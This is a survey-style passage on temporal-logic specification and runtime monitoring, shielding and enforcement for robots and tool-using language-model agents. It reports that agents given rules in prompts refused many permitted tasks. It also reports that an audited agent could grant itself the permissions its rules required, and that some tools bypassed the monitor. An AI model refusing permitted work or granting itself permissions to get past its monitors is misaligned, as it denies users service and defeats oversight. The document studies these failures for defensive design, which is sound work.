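*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenZ-LTL and reported that it "substantially outperforms" existing methods. The same four researchers then built a benchmark, *SpecRLBench* (2026), which runs the official code of five methods, training each five times. The table compares SpecRLBench's success rates (%) on formulas unlike those used in training with the rates from Jaxolotl.

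| Environment | GenZ-LTL in SpecRLBench | DeepLTL in SpecRLBench | GenZ-LTL in Jaxolotl | DeepLTL in Jaxolotl | GenZ-LTL with full readings in Jaxolotl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 94 | 70 | 99 | 87 | 93 |
| ZoneEnv | 96 | 71 | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Franka arm | 100 | 95 | 100 | 51 | 45 |

GenZ-LTL's lead over DeepLTL shrinks from about 25 points to 12 in LetterWorld and 8 in ZoneEnv. With full readings, it shrinks to 6 and 4 points, respectively. The two benchmarks use different formulas, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. The new code is unlikely to explain the smaller lead, because Jackermeier and colleagues checked it against earlier results on a shared set of ZoneEnv formulas, and all success rates matched to within 1.1 points.

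On the Franka arm, GenZ-LTL's lead grows instead, from 5 points to 49. SpecRLBench's example formulas for the arm use four colours, while Jaxolotl's use eight, which fits the finding that DeepLTL performs poorly with more propositions. With full readings, GenZ-LTL has no lead there.

Neither team is neutral. Jackermeier and Abate helped to develop DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL, and the SpecRLBench team invented GenZ-LTL.

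GenZ-LTL also treats the things to avoid as strict limits rather than as penalties to weigh against progress, an advantage that Jaxolotl's counts of completed cycles don't measure. In one kind of endless LetterWorld task, the agent has to keep visiting some letters and never touch others. Guo and colleagues found that GenZ-LTL agents broke the rule in 3% of runs, compared with 37% for DeepLTL and 56% for GCRL-LTL. This difference should matter more than the number of cycles to an owner who wants the agent never to do something.

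SpecRLBench also puts individually trained agents into a shared ZoneEnv, where a central program tracks the joint formula. When the agents had separate tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded 80% of the time. When they had to be in zones of the same colour at the same time, it succeeded 69% of the time, DeepLTL 51% and GCRL-LTL 44%. The tests ignored collisions. The agents also can't communicate, so none of these methods can handle a rule that requires one agent to wait until another finishes part of its task.

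### Combining skills a robot has already learned

Robots often learn from demonstrations, but nobody can demonstrate every sequence an owner might ask for. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, therefore leave the formula out of training. They use the same demonstrations to train one neural network to propose short sequences of movements and another to predict which propositions will be true after the next change of label. Once given a formula, the controller favors movements that are likely to bring the formula's automaton closer to acceptance.

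For the order wish, ¬bowl U plate, the controller would give *done* a value of 1 and *failed* a value of 0. *Waiting* is one transition from acceptance, so it gets γ, say 0.9. Suppose the robot considers two movements, with these invented predictions:

| | Towards the plate | Towards the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *plate* | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of *bowl* | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of moving to *done* | 0.7 | 0.1 |
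| Probability of moving to *failed* | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Probability of staying in *waiting* | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Score | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The robot moves towards the plate, checks the labels and repeats these steps. The controller treats the two predictions as independent, so it can misjudge cases where propositions tend to be true together.

The method did well in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button. After training on six hours of people playing with these objects, the robot satisfied six complicated formulas 94.3% of the time on average. Two earlier methods, LTLDoG and TeLoGraF, struggled with simpler tasks, such as turning off the light or closing the drawer. Their plans always satisfied the formula, but the robot often didn't achieve the planned result when it carried out the movements.

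Owners can also add a safety rule at the last minute if it concerns something measurable, such as distance from a forbidden area. The controller then adjusts each movement to raise the rule's numerical score, which is much like the scores in signal temporal logic. Across three such rules, the robot completed the task and obeyed the rule 92.7% of the time with the adjustment, compared with 14% without it.

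Zoellner and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers and pouring into one or both of two bowls. One formula required the arm to keep alternating between the bowls, and it did so for three full cycles in all five trials. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small. The controller looks only one label change ahead, so it would presumably do no better than chance on the conveyor belts.

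### Robots that finish the job but break the rules

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has a goal and a separate safety rule written in LTLf, and a monitor checks the rule at every step without intervening. In one group of tasks, for example, the robot has to close a jar before lifting it.

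These ordering rules use "weak until", so a robot that never touches the jar obeys them. Without extra training, the models obeyed the rules in 78–83% of runs but completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the "safe" runs, the robot never touched any relevant object.

Peng and colleagues then trained the models on 40 safe demonstrations of each task. After training, the models both finished the task and obeyed the rule in 7.5% to 29.8% of runs, depending on the model, up from almost zero. Among the runs that reached the goal, 6–21% broke the rule on the way. A test that checked only the final state would have missed these violations.

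The overall violation rate can be misleading even after training. It equals the share of runs in which the robot touches a relevant object, multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. For the model π₀.₅, it was 41% × 54% ≈ 22% before training and 84% × 21% ≈ 18% afterwards. Another model, SmolVLA, also had a lower violation rate after training in the runs where it touched a relevant object, but it did so in so many more runs that its overall rate rose from 17% to 37%.

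Telling the models the rule helped only sometimes. In the jar tasks, stating it in English during training and testing raised the share of π₀.₅'s runs that were safe from 61% to 74%, counting only runs where it touched something. Stating it as a formula raised the share to 69%. English also worked better than the formula for the other two models tested. But in tasks with stacked objects, both versions made π₀.₅ less safe. In these tests, the formulas were more reliable for checking a robot's behavior than for instructing it.

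The team also compared three models' runs in simulation with their runs on a physical Franka arm, in 12 matching settings with 30 runs each. Success rates in simulation correlated closely with those on the real arm (0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but violation rates barely did (0.09). Simulation could therefore show which model was better at finishing safely, but not how often a real robot would break the rule.

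A human operator scored the real runs because the monitor needs information that only the simulator has. The operator applied the same written rules rather than personal preference. The people who taught the table-setting robot also judged its attempts by rules they had been given. A direct test of preferences would show people runs that satisfy the formula and ask whether they object to any.

### What people use instead of formulas

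Robot manufacturers mostly rely on their own graphical programming languages. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) compare four more general notations: behaviour trees, state machines, hierarchical task networks and a standard for drawing business processes. They don't include temporal logic in the comparison. They note that no notation has become the standard, and that the people who have to describe a robot's mission often know the workplace well but have no training in programming.

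Behaviour trees come from video games. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, as in "knock, enter, hand over the tea". A "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds, as in "deliver the tea, or else apologise". A tree specifies the robot's actions, whereas the formula ¬enter W knock (no entering before knocking) only rules out some histories and lets the robot choose among the rest. A tree is therefore easier to execute, but a formula is easier to use for checking a robot that somebody else programmed.

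Filippone and colleagues checked their comparison by sending a questionnaire to experts whose work they had analysed. The experts rated whether the descriptions of the notations they knew were complete and correct. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes in the comparison, but people who invent and study a notation are poor substitutes for a warehouse manager who has to use it.

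## What can a runtime monitor detect or prevent?

A runtime monitor needs only the labels, not the robot's code. But it must evaluate an unfinished history, whereas LTL formulas describe infinite ones.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished history

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, allow three verdicts on the history so far:

- *False*: no continuation would satisfy the formula.
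- *True*: every continuation would satisfy it.
- *Not yet known*: some continuations would satisfy it and others wouldn't.

A monitor returns "false" for a bad prefix and "true" for a good prefix. Bauer and colleagues argue that having only these two verdicts would be misleading, because a tester needs to know whether a formula is true or just hasn't been violated yet.

Here are the verdicts on the household robot's three wishes, for the history in which it forgot to knock.

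| Step | What happens | Order: ¬bowl U plate | Process: ¬enter W knock | Commitment: G(promise → F deliver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The table is bare | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 1 | The robot promises tea | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 2 | It puts down the plate | true | not yet known | not yet known |
| 3 | It puts down the bowl | true | not yet known | not yet known |
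| 4 | It walks into the study | true | false | not yet known |
| 5 | It hands over the tea | true | false | not yet known |

The monitor detects the unannounced entry at the step where it happens. Bauer and colleagues' construction produces a finite automaton that has a verdict attached to each memory state and always gives a verdict at the earliest possible step. For almost all the LTL formulas in a collection of real-world specifications, the automaton had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

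The verdict in the commitment column is always "not yet known". After step 1, the tea may still come. After step 5, the robot may make another promise and never keep it. Even if the tea never comes, the verdict is the same after a million steps. The automaton's two memory states, *clear* and *owing*, therefore have the same verdict. Standard minimization merges them into one, which produces a monitor that gives the same verdict whatever the robot does.

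*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a later version with four verdicts, which splits "not yet known" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitor gives "presumably false" while the robot owes tea and "presumably true" when it doesn't. A user can therefore check whether tea is still owed, though either verdict can still change.

A monitor can't find its verdict on a formula just by combining its verdicts on the parts. For example, "the robot knocks at some point, or it never knocks" is true from the start, although neither half is known to be true or false yet. Bauer and colleagues claimed that nobody could define the three-valued logic from a formula's parts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) does so by giving each part a set of histories, including the beginnings that settle whether the part is true, instead of a single verdict.

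### Which violations have a moment

A property is a *safety property* if every history that violates it has a bad prefix, so a violation always becomes certain at some point. The process wish is a safety property. A property is a *co-safety property* if every history that satisfies it has a good prefix. The order wish is a co-safety property because its outcome is fixed once the plate arrives. It isn't a safety property, because a robot that never puts anything on the table violates it, yet the monitor never returns "false".

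A formula is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation could still lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses the standard term "ugly prefix" for a beginning after which no verdict is possible. The commitment wish isn't monitorable because every beginning is an ugly prefix for it. The patrol formula G F stove isn't monitorable either.

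If the promise has a deadline, as in G(promise → (¬dinner U deliver)), the monitor gives the verdict "false" as soon as dinner starts while the robot still owes tea. This formula is monitorable, but it is not a safety property, because if dinner never starts, the robot can fail to deliver the tea without any moment of violation. It is not a co-safety property either, because the robot may break its next promise however many it has kept. Bauer and colleagues proved that some properties of this kind are monitorable, contrary to a popular belief that monitoring works only for safety properties. Replacing "until" with "weak until" turns the formula into a safety property, because only the start of dinner can then break a promise.

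Owners can also combine monitorable rules with "and" or "or". The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) state that the resulting formula is also monitorable. This is because some continuation settles the first of the original formulas, and a further continuation settles the second.

### From reporting to preventing

A verdict of "false" at step 4 comes too late to help the person in the study, because the robot is already in the room. To prevent a violation, the monitor must receive each action before the robot carries it out and be able to block that action.

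The simplest way to enforce a rule is to halt the run just before the first action that would break it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) takes this idea from Schneider's 2000 work on computer security. A formula is *enforceable* by halting only if it is a safety property, because any other formula can be violated in a way that halting cannot prevent. Halting can even cause a violation, for example if the monitor switches off a robot that still has to bring someone tea.

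A gentler monitor blocks the action and lets the robot try something else. The designer must then decide whether a blocked attempt counts as part of the history. If the robot tries to walk in without knocking and the blocked attempt counts as *enter*, the automaton moves to *failed* for good, and the robot can't go in even after it knocks. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore separates attempts from completed effects. The monitor checks each new attempt against what has happened, and a separate log can record the failed attempts.

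Ferrando also proves that blocking prevents every violation of a safety rule under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the monitor.
- The monitor deals with one action at a time.
- It rejects every action that would break the rule.
- If it rejects an action or breaks down, the action doesn't happen.

The first condition is easy to get wrong. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) audited their own system and found three tools that could store a record without passing the check on where records may go. They also found that the agent could issue itself the permissions that some rules required. They fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any the agent had issued itself.

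### Shielding

Blocking only the last step before a violation can be too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper's solution is a *shield*, which allows only actions after which the agent can keep satisfying the specification.

A program computes the shield before training by treating the task as a game between the agent and its environment. It starts with the set of failed states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment could cause a failure whatever the agent does. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of these states.

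Suppose the robot needs three steps to make and deliver tea, plus up to two more if somebody else is using the kettle. In the worst case, the tea arrives five steps after the promise, so the shield blocks the promise if dinner is fewer than five steps away. If dinner is exactly five steps away, the robot may make the promise, but the shield then allows it only to work on the tea. If dinner is ten steps away, the robot has time to do other things first.

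The shield can list the allowed actions before the agent chooses one, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Neither method requires changing the agent's reward. The guarantee holds from the first step of training, however badly the agent behaves, and doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works.

The guarantee depends on a model of the environment. A coarse model is enough, and for the tea it needs only the time until dinner and the longest possible delay. But the model has to cover everything the real environment could do. If the delay can last three steps and the model assumes a shorter maximum, the shield will allow promises the robot can't keep. A more pessimistic model avoids this mistake but blocks more promises the robot would have kept.

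In an environment with some randomness, there may be no completely safe action, so the designer has to choose an acceptable level of risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool for small grid worlds that generates the model automatically, computes the shield once before training and lets the user vary the accepted level of risk. The tool can generate the model because a grid world is already a program, but somebody would have to build the model for a real kitchen.

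Shielding can speed up learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones and were the only agents that never broke the safety rule. When the shield was phased out, the agents' performance stayed close to that of agents that kept it.

A monitor that blocks rule violations can also prevent the agent from finishing some tasks. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested a shield on 400 simulated medical evacuations. The shield tries each action on a copy of its world model and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. The planner tried to minimize evacuation time and had no information about the rules for sharing casualty records. Without the shield, the planner delivered the casualty's record in every episode but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the shield, it broke no rules and delivered the record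 in 85%. In the other 60 episodes, it couldn't reach any facility that the rules allowed. The shield met its specification in those episodes, but a doctor waiting for the record might have wanted a different outcome.

### Language-model agents that use tools

Many language-model agents act by calling tools, such as functions that look up a purchase or issue a refund. The rules for these agents often concern the order of actions. For example, "Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund" can be written as ¬refund W verify, which has the same form as the rule about knocking. Part of the labelling is easier than for a household robot, because the software can record exactly which tools the agent called.

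*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs. Designers write its rules with terms such as "Before" and "After". One rule for an online shop lets the agent look up an order only if it has already found the customer's account and that account owns the order. Unlike ordinary LTL formulas, Agent-C's rules can compare the data in different calls.

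Agent-C adds the proposed call to the history and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the verdict is "false", and the language model must produce a different call.

Agent-C checks whether the session can still continue in a way that satisfies the rules, so it looks further ahead than a monitor that checks only past actions. It isn't a full shield, because its solver has no model of how the tools behave. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C will allow the agent to open a file even when the closing tool is broken, because a continuation that closes the file is still logically possible. Agent-C also can't force the agent to close the file. If the agent tries to finish while the file is open, the session ends with an error, and the proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without an error.

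Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 retail and 50 airline) with written policies. *Conformance* is the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and *utility* is the percentage in which it followed the policy and also completed the task. Each cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance | Utility |
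|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The design guarantees perfect conformance if the policy is encoded correctly, so the utility figures are more informative. Utility rose in every row, even though blocking calls could easily have left more tasks unfinished. Some of the rise may come from the definition of utility, which counts a completed task only if the agent also followed the policy.

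AgentSpec, an earlier system with hand-written rules, achieved 38.7% utility with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, slightly higher than Agent-C, but only 79% conformance. Agent-C made the Qwen3-32B agent about 44% slower on ordinary tasks. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without help, but a low violation rate doesn't guarantee that they will always follow the rules.

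### Contracts and promises

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, writes each rule as a contract with two LTLf formulas, one for an assumption about the environment and one for what the agent guarantees if that assumption holds. This helps determine who is at fault when something goes wrong, which a single formula doesn't show. For example, the household robot could guarantee that it will deliver the tea it promised if nobody locks the kitchen.

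ContrAgent was tested on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service. A written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the tasks under four conditions.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed (%) | Forbidden tasks blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91 | 32 |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| A second language model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
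| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many tasks it should have done. This got worse as the procedure got longer. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them.

A customer-service session has an end, so ContrAgent can also handle promises without deadlines. If the agent has to send a confirmation after each refund, the contract stays pending until it does. When the session is about to end, the system reminds the agent of anything still pending, and if the agent still doesn't act, the verdict becomes "false". The reminder may not work, because in some of the healthcare tasks the agent received a message explaining why its call was blocked and never tried again.

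The same contracts can check recorded sessions. On τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a procedural rule. Nearly all of its successful sessions broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues left out that rule, the share of tasks completed four times without a violation rose to between 19% and 59%. The rule is in the written policy, but few customers would care about it, so the score of zero is a poor measure of how well the agent served them.

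### Several monitors at once

Some rules depend on more than the order of events. In Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues' evacuation scenario, an aircraft with a protective medical marking must not carry anything without a medical purpose. Their system checks where the aircraft is going, whether it has been granted the marking, and whether the free text in its cargo list mentions something like ammunition. Flying across the front line and carrying ammunition are each lawful, so the system must combine all three facts before it refuses the flight.

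Their system also uses four verdicts, but for a different purpose. Here, "presumably violated" means the evidence comes from an unreliable check, such as a keyword search. The designer can choose to block such an action or pass it to a human.

Ferrando's AgenticRV lets designers combine monitors written in different languages. In one scripted test, a temporal monitor checked whether an agent had recent approval before it repaired a computer system, and an ordinary program checked the reports the agent sent out. The agent made 34 tool calls, six of which broke a rule. Each monitor alone let two of the six through, but together they blocked all six and none of the permitted calls.

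### What the history has to contain

A monitor can give correct verdicts only if the history it reads is detailed enough. Ferrando's requirement is that any two histories that look the same to the monitor must have the same correct verdict. In another of his tests, an agent had approval to report on one incident but tried to report on a different one. The monitor blocked the report when the history included incident numbers, but allowed it when they were left out, because the history then looked just like one with the right approval.

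Existing records often don't meet this requirement. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) examined three public collections of recorded agent sessions. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 sessions in the first, 6 of 483 in the second and 2 of 571 in the third. None of the collections recorded real times or the state of the system before and after each action. If approvals aren't recorded, a monitor checking the rule "no deletion without approval" treats every deletion as a violation.

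Adding a field for approvals wouldn't be enough, because in the first collection the user sends only one message, at the start, and has no chance to approve anything. The τ-bench recordings, by contrast, average about seven user turns, and in 52.5% of them the user explicitly gives permission before the agent changes something.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues propose recording twelve things about every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the information, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. A household robot's owner would need much the same information to check who promised tea to whom and who cancelled it.

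### How much of a preference can a monitor carry?

Monitors work well for prohibitions and rules about order. For example, a monitor can enforce almost all of a person's preference for a knock before every entry, as long as the sensors detect knocks reliably.

Quality is harder to monitor, because a monitor can check it only if a label records it. *Deliver* is true whether the tea is hot or cold, and adding a label for "hot" only helps if there is a thermometer. There is no such instrument for "polite" or "helpful". Xiao and colleagues used their contracts to check recorded sessions and caught 87% of the unsafe ones. The sessions they missed were unsafe because of the meaning of the text, not the procedure. A language model could judge the meaning and supply the label, but the monitor's verdict would then be no more reliable than the model's judgement.

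A monitor also can't determine intent from labels. A robot that knocks to warn the person in the study produces the same history as one that knocks only because the door won't unlock otherwise. In the evacuation scenario, misusing the medical marking may be perfidy, a serious breach of the laws of war, but only if somebody intended to deceive. The monitor can't establish intent, so it blocks the flight based on the observable facts alone.

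A monitor that blocks actions handles trade-offs poorly because it gives its rule absolute priority. If smoke is coming from the study, the robot still has to knock before entering. The designer can add an exception by writing ¬enter W (knock ∨ smoke), but only for emergencies they have thought of. A monitor can also run a preference automaton and report the rank of the history so far, which shows the owner how bad a breach is. But to block an action, it has to turn that rank into a yes-or-no decision.

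A monitor is much better at stopping an agent from doing the wrong thing than at getting it to do the right thing. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues note that their system can't express the requirement that a casualty reach a surgical facility, because all its rules concern the past and the present. One rule forbids launching a flight for an urgent casualty more than an hour after the report, but a planner that launched no flights would never break it.
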